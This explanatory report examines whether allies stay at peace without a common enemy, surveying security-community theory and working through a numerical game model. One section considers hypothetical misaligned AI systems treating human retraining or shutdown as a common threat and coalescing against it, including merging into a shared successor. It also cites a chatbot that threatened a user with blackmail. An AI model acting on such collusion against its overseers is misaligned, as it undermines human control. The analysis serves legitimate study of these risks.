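# Security Communities and Shared Identity: Can Allies, Including AI Systems, Stay at Peace Without a Common Threat?

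## What a security community is and what question it answers

A security community is a group whose members dependably expect to settle their disputes with one another without large-scale force. The standard example in international relations is the United States and Canada, which have separate governments and a long unfortified border. Richard Van Wagenen coined the term in the early 1950s, and the political scientist Karl Deutsch made it known. In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), Deutsch and his colleagues asked whether the countries around the North Atlantic could become a group whose members were highly unlikely to go to war with one another.

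Most of those countries were then allies against the Soviet Union. If governments unite because they fear a third party, what keeps them from turning on each other once they have beaten it? Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece joined forces in the Balkan League of 1912 to attack Turkey, won, and were fighting one another by the summer of 1913. According to *Why NATO Endures*, members of alliances before 1939 often feared their partners as much as their enemies, and saw those partners as "temporary accomplices and future rivals". Deutsch and the scholars who later took up his idea hold that members who come to see themselves as one group can stay at peace without a common enemy.

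### Alliances face outward, security communities inward

In *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse*, the political scientist Walt (1997) defines an alliance as a formal or informal commitment to security cooperation between states. Its core is a promise of military support against some outside party in certain circumstances. A treaty is not essential, since governments may help each other a great deal without one. This report uses "alliance" more broadly to mean any agreement or practice of mutual support, usually against an outside party, so that the word also covers agents other than states. A common threat is an outside party that each ally fears and that gives the allies a reason to work together. Walt argues that the level of threat depends on the other side's relative power, nearness, capacity to attack and perceived intentions. A threat can therefore disappear without a battle if the allies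 stop believing that the other side means them harm.

None of this requires the allies to trust each other. The United Kingdom, the United States and the Soviet Union had very different regimes and fought the Second World War together out of convenience. A security community also doesn't require an alliance. Its members need only expect that their own quarrels will not end in war, even if they have never promised to defend each other against anyone.

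In 1957, Deutsch and his co-authors defined a security community as a group of people so integrated that there is "real assurance that the members of that community will not fight each other ..." and will settle their disputes some other way. In an amalgamated security community, formerly independent units have merged under a common government, as the American colonies did when they formed the United States. In a pluralistic security community, the members keep separate governments. Deutsch's team came to think the pluralistic form was the more promising way to eliminate war over large areas.

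A merger alone does not provide the assurance. The United States had a common government in 1861 and still fought a civil war, while Sweden and Norway dissolved their union in 1905 without a war. *Domestic Instability and Security Communities* argues that large-scale violence inside a country also rules out a pluralistic security community, because it makes people insecure, can spill over borders and breeds distrust between governments.

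### "Dependable expectations of peaceful change"

In Deutsch's shorthand, members of such a community have "dependable expectations of peaceful change", and each part of the phrase states a separate condition.

The definition includes the word "change" because members still have conflicts as they compete and renegotiate borders, trade terms and rights. A group that kept the peace only by freezing every existing arrangement would not qualify. Adler and Barnett's *Security Communities* (1998), which revived Deutsch's concept after the Cold War, takes "peaceful" to mean that members neither expect organised violence as a way of settling disputes nor prepare for it. This standard is much stricter than an absence of war. North and South Korea, for example, have not fought a full-scale war since 1953, but they do not meet the standard because both have spent the decades since preparing for one.

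Expectations matter to peace because two governments with identical interests could end up either disarmed or heavily armed, depending on what each believes about the other. Suppose two former allies each keep an army on their common border. Both governments would prefer that both armies went home, but a government that disbands its army alone is worse off than before. A government that doubts its neighbour therefore keeps its army, which gives the neighbour grounds for the same doubt. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which restraint is each side's best choice only if it expects restraint from the other.

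"Dependable" is the hardest part to define. Deutsch declined to say how many years of peace are enough. He held that if people on both sides neither fear war nor prepare for it, it matters little how long they took to get there, though a peace that persists may grow firmer. Adler and Barnett admit that they cannot improve on this, and add only that one should look for entrenched habits of settling conflicts peacefully. They also suspect that a group that relies heavily on enforcement to keep its members in line is probably not a security community. Evidence remains a problem, because a pair of countries that has never faced a serious crisis may look, from outside, just like a pair that could survive one.

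The phrase also leaves open where the expectations come from. Governments might expect peace because each can deter the other, because both profit from trade, or because their people have come to identify with one another. Adler and Barnett tie the concept closely to this sense of identification. For them, a security community has shared identities and values, dealings across many areas of life, and a willingness to give without immediate return. It is safer to treat shared identity as a proposed cause than as part of the definition. Otherwise, the claim that shared identity produces dependable peace would be true by definition, and no historical case could count against it. Under the looser definition, peace based on mutual deterrence still does not qualify, because deterrence involves preparing to fight. Peace based on trade could qualify, and the identity theory would not explain that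 security community.

### What can happen when the threat is gone

The default prediction, from Walt's balance-of-threat theory, is that an alliance loses cohesion as the threat that produced it fades. Governments usually join forces against whatever endangers them most, and membership limits their freedom of action. When the enemy weakens or comes to look less hostile, they benefit less from the alliance but are still constrained by it. If one ally meanwhile grows much stronger, it needs the others less, and they may begin to see it as the new danger. Walt expects offensive alliances to be especially fragile, because victory removes their purpose and leaves spoils to quarrel over. He presents these as tendencies, and half of his article is about alliances that outlive their original purpose.

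Arguments about alliances often fail to distinguish three outcomes: the alliance may continue, it may lapse while the former allies stay at peace, or the former allies may begin preparing to fight each other. When the theorist Kenneth Waltz called NATO "a disappearing thing" after the Cold War, he was predicting what would happen to the organisation. Even if he had been right, France and Germany would not necessarily have armed against each other.

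The survival of an alliance is weak evidence for the theory of security communities for much the same reason. The members may have found a new enemy, or they may keep an existing organisation because that is easier than building another, as the political scientists Celeste Wallander and Robert Keohane proposed for NATO. Neither explanation requires a shared identity. The informative cases are those where mutual defence no longer gives allies a reason for restraint. If former allies then neither fear nor prepare for war with each other, the theory gains support, provided that deterrence, distance and exhaustion do not explain the peace. The theory would be seriously weakened if allies with a strong sense of belonging together started to arm against one another.

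Many scholars have treated this last outcome as the normal one. Davis, in *Victims of Success?*, a research report for NATO, explains their reasoning, which comes from balance-of-power theory. First, victors fall out over the spoils. Even when both would gain from a division, each has to consider who will gain more, because if the spoils split two to one, the larger winner may use its surplus against the smaller. Second, with the main enemy gone, the strongest remaining powers are the former allies, so each becomes the other's most serious potential threat.

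Davis then examined victorious great-power coalitions from the defeat of Napoleon to 1945 to see whether the allies fell out and, if so, whether they did so for the reasons the theory gives. Only the break-up of the Second World War coalition fitted the theory, and only in part. Allies who quarrelled did so more often over political or ideological disagreements, especially about the principles on which to build the post-war order. His sample is small and leaves out lesser powers such as the Balkan states, whose alliance broke up much as the pessimists would expect, but it shows that rupture after victory is not automatic. It also shows that disagreement about values can break a coalition. This is encouraging for Deutsch's side, but it does not prove that agreement about values will keep the peace, which that side needs to show.

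### Likeness, shared identity and goal overlap

People who say that allies "have a lot in common" may mean any of three things. One is likeness, which is similarity in makeup, behaviour or values. Two cooks, Ana and Ben, are alike if they trained at the same school and season a soup in the same way, even if they feel no sense of belonging together. Another is shared identity, which is that sense of belonging. If Ana and Ben share an identity, Ana counts it as her own loss when a customer humiliates Ben.

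Goal overlap measures how much one agent values resources used for another agent's goals, compared with resources used for its own. Suppose Ana and Ben both want to be head chef and the restaurant needs only one. Money the owner spends on promoting Ben is worth nothing to Ana, so on this matter their goal overlap is zero, even if they are alike and fond of each other. The farmer who sells them vegetables cannot cook and feels no attachment to the kitchen, but he badly wants the restaurant to stay open. A hundred pounds he spends on keeping it open is worth nearly as much to Ana as a hundred pounds of her own spent the same way. Ana's and the farmer's goals overlap heavily, though the two are hardly alike and have no shared identity.

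The cooks would state their goals in the same words, "I become head chef," but they are rivals because each goal refers to the cook who holds it. Such goals are self-referential, and two parties with identical self-referential goals can be complete rivals. If both cooks had wanted the restaurant to get the best available head chef, whoever that was, their identical goals would have made them partners.

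Shared identity usually shows up as in-group favouritism, treating members of one's own group better than outsiders. Ana might offer her spare shifts to other cooks before waiters. But she might also do that because cooks return favours, so her behaviour doesn't prove that she shares an identity with them.

The distinction between likeness and shared identity bears on the best-known objection to Deutsch. Adler and Barnett quote Walt's view that groups with similar traits and values are hardly immune to discord, and that "family quarrels" are often especially bitter. This seems right as an objection to the idea that likeness brings peace. To argue against shared identity, Walt also needs his further claim that loyalties are malleable and can change quickly. Only evidence can settle whether they change too quickly to support dependable expectations.

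### The question for AI systems

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment more broadly, as any propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The report gives the example of an early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail, and says it is unclear whether such episodes foreshadow a loss of human control.

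Several misaligned AI systems might exist at once, each with different goals. Some might belong to one model family, meaning that a single developer made them from a common line of training, while others come from competing companies. Humans can retrain, replace or shut down any of them, so human control is a common threat to their goals. The systems might then cooperate against it without caring about each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay on an online forum, argues that powerful parties that hate one another can still combine to exploit weaker ones, because they can communicate and bargain with each other faster and more often than the weaker parties can with anybody. One commenter replied with the example of the Axis powers, a "coalition of necessity" that he thought would have broken into conflict if it had won.

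This coalition is hypothetical, since nobody has seen AI systems with different goals overcome human control and then have to deal with one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges that it is uncertain whether a superintelligent system's goals would conflict with human ones. But if such a coalition did form, would anything besides the common obstacle hold its members together?

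These terms need some adjustment to apply to AI systems. Large-scale force could occur without armies if one system disabled another, overwrote it, or seized the computers it runs on. Expectations are fairly easy to study, because one can look for predictions of attack and preparations against it without deciding whether a system feels anything. Shared identity is harder. A model may describe itself as part of a group merely because it learned from text by people who talk that way, so its choices are better evidence than its self-descriptions, especially choices that require it to give something up. Similarity, which common training data and methods might well produce, is weak evidence by itself, because two copies of one model that each pursue "my own score" are in the same position as Ana and Ben.

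There is some reason to start from the pessimistic default. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* draws a parallel between common arguments for expecting advanced AI to seek power and neorealism, which holds that states with no authority above them must look to their own security. If the parallel holds, AI systems no longer under human control would each have to protect themselves from the others. They might escape this position by merging. The forum essay describes a version in which they build a single successor whose values are a weighted sum of their own, then hand it all their resources. That would be amalgamation in Deutsch's sense, and the danger would come during construction, when each system could still try to sabotage the successor in its own favour. If the systems stayed separate, each with its own goals and the means to harm the rest, they would need what Deutsch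 called a pluralistic security community, or they would live under deterrence.

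## Theories of how shared identity makes peace dependable

From historical cases of integration and break-up, Deutsch and his colleagues concluded that a pluralistic security community needs three things. E-IR's *Considering its Eurocentric origins, can the Security Communities theory be successfully applied*, a student essay, quotes the conditions from their 1957 book. Members need compatible "major values relevant to political decision-making". Their governments must be able to respond to each other's needs, messages and actions quickly, adequately and without violence. Each government must also be able to predict what the others will do.

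Compatible values need not be identical. Two governments can disagree about religion or welfare spending as long as neither holds a principle that requires it to overthrow the other. A responsive government has officials who will hear a neighbour's objection, for example to a planned dam on a shared river, and who have the authority to change the plan before anyone considers sabotage. If such disputes have gone well for years, both governments can predict how the next one will go, so neither needs to station soldiers at the dam.

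Deutsch also wrote of a "we-feeling", a mixture of sympathy, loyalty and trust in which people partly identify with one another. He thought it grew out of communication, as people in different countries traded, migrated, travelled and studied together. To detect it, he compared the growth of traffic between societies with the growth of traffic inside them. Adler and Barnett object that such figures leave out the social relations that develop around the traffic. A count of the letters sent between two countries, for instance, doesn't show whether they were friendly or hostile.

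None of the three conditions involves an enemy. Adler and Barnett report, however, that Deutsch considered war or a common threat a "sufficient or necessary condition" for generating an interest in a security community. This wording conflates the claim that a threat always produces the interest with the claim that the interest never arises without one. The 1957 book appears to have been more cautious, treating foreign military threats as helpful to integration but not essential. On either reading, the threat bears on how a community starts, but Deutsch did not make it a condition for keeping the community going once the enemy has gone.

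### From a trigger to trust

Deutsch's conditions describe a working security community better than they explain how governments form one. Adler and Barnett try to explain this with a three-tier framework, in which each tier provides the causes of the next.

The process begins with a trigger, which is anything that makes governments turn towards one another and coordinate their policies. It can be an outside threat, a new technology, a shift in trade or migration, damage to the environment, or a new idea about what governments could achieve together. Adler and Barnett do not expect trust or fellow feeling at this point. They also hold that different beginnings can lead to the same end, so a community that began as an alliance against an enemy is not necessarily weaker than one that began with trade. But they call the process path-dependent, meaning that early choices persist because people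 benefit from them, identify with them and find them increasingly hard to reverse. Allies who built all their joint institutions around fighting one enemy may therefore struggle to adapt them.

Some of these triggers resemble the outcome they are supposed to explain. Adler and Barnett allow that people who already have similar cultures, or who imagine a common future, may set out to build a community for that reason. Beyer (2005), in *A Presentation of Emanuel Adler's Concepts of Integration*, points out that this risks circularity, because the model then explains one change in how people think by an earlier one. She would accept only crises and similar outside pressures as triggers. This restriction seems sound, but it makes the theory somewhat more dependent on threats. The crisis need not involve an enemy, since population growth or pollution would count, but a group with no pressing problem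 would have no way to start building a community.

The second tier contains the factors that turn coordination into mutual trust and collective identity. Adler and Barnett divide them into structures (power and knowledge) and processes (transactions, organisations and social learning).

Power matters because communities tend to form around strong members. A strong state can push the others to keep to a common position and reward them for it. It can also attract them, as when governments of the former Eastern bloc asked to join the "Club of Europe" without waiting for an invitation. Knowledge here means shared understandings about which conduct is legitimate. If two governments both regard a court ruling as the proper end of a border dispute, they have a resource that two equally rich and well-armed governments may lack.

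Transactions are exchanges of any kind, from trade to symbolic gestures. Organisations make them safer by setting rules and checking whether members keep them. They also give officials a place to meet and learn how their counterparts see the world. Social learning, the most ambitious of these processes, happens when officials revise their picture of a neighbour, and perhaps of their own country, until sending a patrol over the border no longer seems sensible. A government that stops the patrols only because each incident costs it money has adapted its methods without this change in outlook.

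These processes contribute to the third tier, mutual trust and collective identity. Adler and Barnett define trust as "believing despite uncertainty". They argue that trust logically comes before identity, since people need at least some trust before they see others as part of their own group. Trust and identity then strengthen each other. As trust grows, governments rely less on inspectors and more on what they believe about one another.

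Adler and Barnett describe two ways shared identity could make peace dependable, depending on how close the members are. In a loosely coupled community, members keep full sovereignty, but each places the others in a category to which it also belongs, such as "democracy". This gives each government a rough idea of how the others think, which makes their behaviour easier to predict. In a tightly coupled community, members aid each other and share some powers of government. Shared identity also changes what these members want, because each one's interests become partly interchangeable with the group's. Attacking another member would therefore damage something the attacker values.

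Adler and Barnett's main illustration is France, which left NATO's integrated command in the 1960s and insisted on an independent nuclear force. Its allies did not treat this as a military threat, though they worried a great deal about possible Iraqi or Iranian nuclear weapons. The contrast shows that weapons alone do not determine fear. It is weaker evidence that shared identity is why the allies did not fear France, because France remained in the alliance and they all still faced the Soviet Union.

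The order of the tiers is also open to doubt. In Adler and Barnett's own volume, Sean Shore argues that the United States and Canada demilitarised their border because of power politics, and that a sense of common identity came later. If he is right, identity may sometimes preserve a peace that began for other reasons.

### Signs of a maturing community

Adler and Barnett divide the development of a community into nascent, ascendant and mature stages. They present these as aids to research and do not claim that every group must pass through them. The table lists the signs they suggest.

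| Stage | What members are doing | What an observer can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Nascent | Coordinating policy for safety, cheaper dealings or more exchange | Frequent diplomatic contact; new organisations that check whether members keep their promises |
| Ascendant | Building denser ties and deeper trust, with the beginnings of a shared identity | Arms purchases that assume reliance on one another; shared intelligence; less need for the checking organisations |
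| Mature, loosely coupled | Expecting peace and practising self-restraint | Borders without defences against invasion; war plans that leave out fellow members; decisions by consensus; a common definition of threats |
| Mature, tightly coupled | Giving mutual aid and sharing some authority | Pooled military forces; free movement of people; joint action against internal threats; common laws or enforcement |

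Several of these signs would also appear in an ordinary alliance under pressure. Governments that fear a powerful enemy share intelligence, buy compatible weapons and have no troops to spare for guarding against each other. Adler and Barnett concede that a security organisation at the nascent stage can be virtually indistinguishable from a strategic alliance. Public talk of a "community" is even weaker evidence, because it takes little effort. The most telling sign is probably how governments plan militarily after the enemy has gone, when they have troops to spare.

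Under this framework, security communities can also decline. Values and identities can change, and the same contacts that built trust can spread suspicion. Ole Wæver, another contributor to the volume, argues that Western Europe became peaceful as governments gradually stopped treating their relations with one another as a security matter, and that they could start doing so again.

It is less clear what would count as failure. Adler and Barnett write that war among members is compelling evidence that a community no longer exists. But in a note to *Governing Anarchy* (1996), they suggest that two members might fight without ending the wider community, much as a murder does not end a town. That may be reasonable for a group of thirty, but for a pair of former allies it would make the theory almost impossible to refute, so the stricter statement is the one to use.

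### Why likeness is not enough

Adler and Barnett's approach belongs to constructivism, the view that governments' interests and identities depend partly on ideas they form through dealing with each other. Alexander Wendt is its best-known theorist in international relations. In Katzenstein's *The Culture of National Security* (1996), Wendt and two co-authors observe that Canada and Cuba have roughly comparable material power relative to the United States, yet one is an ally and the other a threat, a difference they attribute to ideas. The comparison is evidence against the view that relative power explains everything, but it is weaker evidence against Walt's balance-of-threat theory, since Cuba had aligned itself with the Soviet Union and once hosted Soviet missiles.

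Wendt gave a fuller account of where collective identity comes from in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999). He named four causes:

- **Interdependence:** what happens to each party depends on what the others choose, as with two countries that draw water from one river.
- **Common fate:** each party's survival or welfare depends on what happens to the group as a whole. An enemy that treats them all alike produces it, even if they have never dealt with one another.
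- **Homogeneity:** the parties are alike in their form of organisation or type of government.
- **Self-restraint:** each party holds back from exploiting or absorbing the others.

Interdependence, common fate and homogeneity all give governments a motive to identify with one another, but none of them removes the risk of doing so. A government that begins to treat its neighbour's welfare as its own becomes easier to exploit, and a small country may fear that a large partner will absorb it. Wendt therefore holds that a collective identity needs self-restraint and at least one of the other three factors, and that it becomes more likely as more of them are present.

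He doubted homogeneity for two reasons. Governments that grow alike in some respects may start to magnify their remaining differences, and they may have less to offer each other. Two countries that both grow wheat and import machinery compete for the same customers, while a wheat exporter and a machine exporter need each other. Likeness therefore doesn't guarantee goal overlap, and it can reduce it. Likeness matters to identity mainly when the parties notice it, consider it important and have some reason to believe that the others will show restraint.

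On this account, interdependence or homogeneity could replace a common threat, which is only one source of common fate. Self-restraint has no substitute, and this creates a difficulty because the theory uses shared identity to explain why governments restrain themselves, yet requires restraint before that identity can form.

Wendt argues that early restraint can come from sources other than shared identity. Governments may obey a rule out of self-interest for so long that they come to accept it. Domestic institutions may limit what leaders can do abroad, or a government may restrict its own options to reassure others. This avoids the circularity, but former allies with no such source of restraint cannot count on identity to provide it.

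### Democratic allies

Thomas Risse-Kappen, in the volume Katzenstein edited, thinks that democracies have a source of shared identity in their domestic politics. They settle disputes at home by voting, law and compromise, and their leaders carry these habits into relations with governments they recognise as democratic. Open debate also lets outsiders see how decisions are made and makes a surprise attack hard to prepare. Each democracy can therefore infer that the others are peaceful towards it. Over time, this inference grows into a sense of community, and allies develop duties to consult one another that go beyond their treaty.

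Risse-Kappen uses this argument to reverse the usual explanation of NATO. If power alone had decided whom states feared, Western Europeans should have feared the United States, the strongest country in the world. He argues that the allies' shared values came first and shaped whom they feared, so they saw the Soviet Union as a threat partly because of how it governed at home and behaved in Eastern Europe. If so, the community should survive the Soviet collapse. As evidence, he cites quarrels among the allies, such as the Suez crisis of 1956, when allies were angry that their partners had broken an obligation to consult. These crises are good evidence that the members felt such obligations, but they happened while the Soviet threat still existed, so they cannot show what happens without it.

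The essay on E-IR goes further and suggests that Deutsch was describing democracies, whether he knew it or not. Adler and Barnett are more careful. They say liberal ideas might help by giving people in different countries similar views about government, tolerance and law, and by encouraging independent associations that form ties across borders. They add that other shared projects might also work, such as the commitment to economic development in Southeast Asia, and that anyone who claims a link between particular ideas and peace has to demonstrate it.

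Theorists also disagree about whether members need much contact. In the 1998 framework, trust grows out of repeated dealings. According to Beyer, Adler argued in a 1997 article that a government could rely on another simply from knowing what kind of state it was, if both defined themselves by the same norms. Members who rarely meet could then form a community. Beyer finds the reasoning close to circular, since the norms define the identities that sustain them. Another worry is that any government can call itself a democracy, and without a record of dealings the others have little protection against a false label.

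Walt expects most alliances to weaken when the threat does, but in *Why Alliances Endure or Collapse* he lists shared identity among several reasons why an alliance might outlive its purpose. The others include a powerful leader willing to bear the costs, domestic groups that benefit, and well-developed institutions. In the strongest case, which Walt considers possible but unusual, the members see themselves as parts of a single political community and would hardly think of leaving. NATO has had a powerful leader, elaborate institutions and a good deal of common identity at the same time, so we cannot tell from its survival which of them was responsible.

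### If intentions can change

John Mearsheimer, a realist, denies that shared identity can make peace dependable. He argues in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994/95) that no higher authority can rescue a state from attack. Other states have weapons, and no government can be certain what they intend. Even an accurate judgement of their intentions may no longer hold after the next election or coup. Since a mistake could be fatal, a prudent government keeps the means to defend itself and watches for shifts in relative power, however friendly its neighbours seem.

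He also argues, against constructivists in particular, that if ideas rather than material facts make the world peaceful, other ideas can make it violent again. Nothing in constructivism guarantees that a peaceful outlook will replace a realist one, or that something worse, such as fascism, will not replace both.

Constructivists can accept this uncertainty but deny that governments must therefore assume the worst. People cross the road without proof that every driver will stop. Wendt remarked in 1995 that five hundred British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. Governments evidently judge intentions, and arming against a very unlikely attack has its own drawbacks, including alarming neighboring states. An identity that millions of people hold, and that schools, laws and parties reinforce, should also change more slowly than one leader's plans.

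States can also reassure each other in ways that do not depend on knowing each other's intentions. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) accepts that common identities help hold security communities together, but points out that a state can also give fellow members verifiable guarantees that it lacks the offensive capabilities to attack them. A solid record of diplomatic support on important questions may reassure them too. Verified limits answer Mearsheimer's objection because a government whose intentions turn hostile would still need time to build the means of attack. They also make it harder to tell whether shared identity keeps the peace, since two disarmed states could stay at peace without it.

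Mearsheimer is right that identity cannot make peace certain, but Deutsch required only dependable expectations of peace. They disagree about how much former allies still hedge against each other. The evidence fits both views if former allies keep only general-purpose armies, but it favors Mearsheimer if they draw up plans and position forces against each other.

### Loyalty inside, rivalry outside

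Jonathan Mercer agrees that identity is powerful but draws a gloomier conclusion. In *Anarchy and Identity* (1995), he relied on social identity theory, a psychological theory that people sort themselves into groups, compare their group with others and want it to come out ahead. Experimenters have found that people favour their own group even when the groups are trivial. Mercer inferred that states will compete even if they have no history of conflict. He also argued that closer identification within a group sharpens competition with outsiders, so Europeans who feel more European may treat Japan or the United States more as rivals.

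Where outsiders are concerned, this is compatible with everything Deutsch claimed. The harder problem is rivalry between members, because each member state is itself a group, with a flag, an army and a much older claim on its citizens' loyalty than the community has. If comparison breeds rivalry between Europe and Japan, it should also breed rivalry between France and Germany.

One reply to Mercer is that people can belong to a smaller and a larger group at once, as a Bavarian is also a German. Another is that wanting one's own group to do better is very different from wanting to attack another. Adler and Barnett expect rivalry among members and require only that it stay peaceful. So although Mercer's argument doesn't show that security communities must fail, it does suggest a weakness. People have to act on the larger identity when members quarrel, but those quarrels remind them of the smaller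 one.

### Creeds that demand a single leader

In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Walt argued that some shared beliefs divide the people who hold them, such as international communism and pan-Arab nationalism, which call on all followers to unite under one authority. Only one party can lead such a movement, so every other leader who takes the creed seriously has to accept a subordinate place. Each regime also justifies its rule by claiming to interpret the creed correctly, so a neighbour with a different interpretation threatens that rule at home in a way that an unbeliever would not. Liberal democracies do not have this problem, and neither do monarchies, because a king's right to rule does not depend on the obedience of other kings.

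Governments that share the creed "All believers should unite under the true leader" are like the two cooks who both wanted to be head chef, because each government privately adds that it is the true leader. Their apparently common goal is self-referential. Each government wants to lead the others, so agreeing on the creed's wording makes their rivalry worse.

Defenders of the theory can reply that Deutsch required compatible values, and that values are not compatible if they make everyone who holds them compete for one position. I think the reply succeeds, but it means an observer can no longer predict peace by counting shared beliefs. The observer has to ask what each belief requires its holders to do about one another, and has to do so before knowing how their relations turned out, because otherwise "incompatible" will just mean that relations went badly.

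### Habit in place of identity

Vincent Pouliot doubts that a feeling of shared identity is the main reason peace holds in a security community. In *The Logic of Practicality* (2008) he argued that using force against a partner does not occur to officials in such a community, so they have no need of fellow feeling to reject it. They pick up the telephone because that is how one handles a dispute with this country, and they know how to do so much as a person knows how to ride a bicycle. On this view, diplomacy becomes self-evident through practice, and a sense of belonging together may follow from it. Pouliot later interviewed people who dealt with relations between NATO and Russia and concluded that diplomacy had become normal for them but that they could not take it for granted.

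Adler and Barnett had already treated entrenched habits as evidence of a community. Adler went further, and by 2001, as Beyer recounts, he was describing security communities as regions in which people practise peaceful change. The two accounts are similar enough that most successful cases will fit both.

The identity and habit explanations make different predictions about what happens when allies lose their common enemy. Habits that officials formed during the alliance could keep the peace for a while even if nobody felt much attachment. But a routine for settling fishing disputes offers little guidance when a partner's government collapses or a new weapon appears. If shared identity sustains the peace, members should make real sacrifices for each other in situations that no routine covers, whereas habit is the better explanation if they keep the peace only in familiar disputes.

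### Does a community need an outsider?

A shared identity seems to need a boundary between members and outsiders. Adler and Barnett say that people with a collective identity see themselves as a group in relation to other groups, and that a community frequently has an "other" that represents a threat to it. The Lithuanian work *Saugumas ir identitetas transatlantinėje saugumo bendrijoje* traces the transatlantic community to a collective identity that Western countries formed against the Soviet Union. If identity always depended on an enemy, the theory could not explain how allies stay at peace without a common threat. Allies who lost their enemy would lose their shared identity, and then the peace, unless they found a new enemy. In that case, as Beyer observes, integration would only have moved the threat from relations among members to relations with outsiders.

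The argument depends on equating outsiders with enemies. Members may need outsiders to contrast themselves with, but they need not fear them. Canadians can define themselves partly by not being American without expecting the United States to invade. In Risse-Kappen's account, the shared values also came before the threat, so members would still have something in common after it had gone.

In *Security Communities and their Neighbours* (2004), Alex Bellamy asked whether security communities become regional fortresses, closed and hostile to outsiders, or help spread peaceful relations beyond their borders. He compared communities at different stages of maturity and found little support for the idea that building one inevitably produces a fortress. Members often develop ties with outsiders that blur the boundary. This counts against the claim that a community must have an enemy, but it does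 not show that a community could do without outsiders, since every community he studied had some.

The contrast can also be with a group's own past. Wæver argues that the "other" against which Western Europeans defined their community was Europe's history of repeated wars. Such a past may hold a group together for longer than an enemy would, because an enemy can surrender or change its policy. It works only for members who had such a past and still regard it as a warning. Allies who have never fought each other would have to take that warning from wars between others.

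## A worked model of two former allies

A small numerical example helps show how much former allies must care about each other before peace between them becomes dependable. The example is this reference's own, and its numbers don't come from any study.

Two victors hold a prize worth 1, such as the territory of the enemy they have just beaten. Each must decide whether to wait or strike without knowing what the other will do. If both wait, they share the prize equally. A side that strikes alone wins the whole prize with probability 0.8, and if both strike, each has an even chance of winning it. Any fight lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, whoever wins. A lone striker can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and its victim 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The table gives the expected payoff to the side choosing the row.

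| | Other side waits | Other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Strike** | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A government that strikes gets 0.7 instead of 0.5 if the other side waits, and 0.4 instead of 0.1 if the other side strikes too. Striking is better in both cases, so two self-interested governments both strike and get 0.4 each, although they would have got 0.5 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a government that is certain its neighbour will wait still does better by striking.

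### When each side values the other's payoff

Now let each side add w times the other's payoff to its own. If w is 0.6, each side values a gain of 1 to the other at 0.6.

If the other side is going to wait, waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.5w and striking is worth 0.7 + 0.1w, so waiting is better once w exceeds 0.5. If the other side is going to strike, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.7w and striking is worth 0.4 + 0.4w, so waiting is better only once w exceeds 1. The second threshold is so high because a fight reduces the two sides' combined payoff by 0.2 whether one strikes or both do. Holding back when the other side strikes avoids none of that loss and only improves the other side's chance of winning, so a government would do it only if it valued the other's gain above its own.

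Striking still dominates, then, when w is below 0.5, so allies with a w of 0.4 fight even though they care about each other a good deal. When w is above 1, waiting dominates, even if the other side is certain to attack. When w is between 0.5 and 1, each side does best to wait if the other waits and to strike if the other strikes, which makes the situation an assurance game.

In this middle range, a side's best choice depends on the probability p that the other side will wait. Compared with striking, waiting gains 0.4w − 0.2 if the other side waits and loses 0.3 − 0.3w if the other side strikes. Waiting is at least as good as striking when p times the gain is at least (1 − p) times the loss, which means p must be at least 3(1 − w)/(1 + w).

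| Weight on the other's payoff (w) | Confidence needed that the other will wait |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 3/7, or about 0.43 |
| 0.9 | about 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 |

The middle range fits Deutsch's phrase "dependable expectations" because the same w can lead to peace or to war, and either outcome confirms the expectation that led to it. A higher w makes the peace more dependable because confidence can fall further before anyone attacks. At w = 0.6, a border incident that lowers a government's confidence from 0.8 to 0.7 makes it attack, but at w = 0.75 the same incident does not.

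Each side also needs some idea of the other's w, because a shared identity that neither government can recognise in the other does not keep the peace. Suppose A has a w of 0.7, so it waits only if it is at least about 53% confident that B will wait. Suppose A also thinks there is an even chance that B cares nothing for it. An indifferent B would strike, so A can be at most 50% confident that B will wait. A therefore strikes, even if B cares as much as A does.

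The weight w can stand for shared identity, where a government counts its neighbour's losses partly as its own. It can also stand for goal overlap, and the arithmetic is the same. For example, two governments might feel no attachment to each other but both want a river valley protected from floods, so each gets most of what it wants whichever of them holds the land and builds the dams. Two governments can be alike and still have a w of zero if each has the self-referential goal "my country should hold the valley."

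The lower threshold depends heavily on the advantage of striking first. If a lone striker wins with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8, w has to exceed only 1/3. If the probability is below 0.6, even two sides that care nothing for each other are in an assurance game. The same is true at the original probability of 0.8 if fighting costs each side more than 0.3. Verified limits on offensive weapons, which the Carnegie Endowment recommended, could keep the peace by making surprise attacks less likely to succeed. Peace between former allies is therefore poor evidence of a high w unless we also know what they would have gained by attacking.

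### When the two sides choose alike

Likeness may still matter if it leads the two sides to make the same choice. If w is zero again and they choose alike with probability r, a side that waits can expect 0.5r + 0.1(1 − r), and a side that strikes can expect 0.4r + 0.7(1 − r). Waiting is better if r exceeds 6/7, or about 0.86. With r at 0.95, waiting is worth 0.48 and striking 0.415. This argument doesn't require either side to care about the other. That is one reason it comes up in debates about AI systems, since copies of one program may well choose alike.

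Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to wait. The calculation treats a side's own choice as evidence of the other's, as evidential decision theory recommends. Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should consider only what its act brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* points out that one toss of a coin can be evidence about the next without influencing it. Similarly, a government that decides to wait may learn that its neighbour is probably waiting too, but its decision does not make the neighbour wait. Whatever the neighbour is doing, a strike would add 0.2 or 0.3 to the government's payoff.

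A defender of evidential reasoning can reply that pairs who wait get 0.5 each, while pairs who strike get 0.4. The causal theorist answers that each member of a waiting pair was lucky that its partner waited, and would have got 0.7 by striking. Horwich, in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute. In most everyday choices, the act that best indicates a good outcome is also the one that best produces it, so the same act is rational under both theories.

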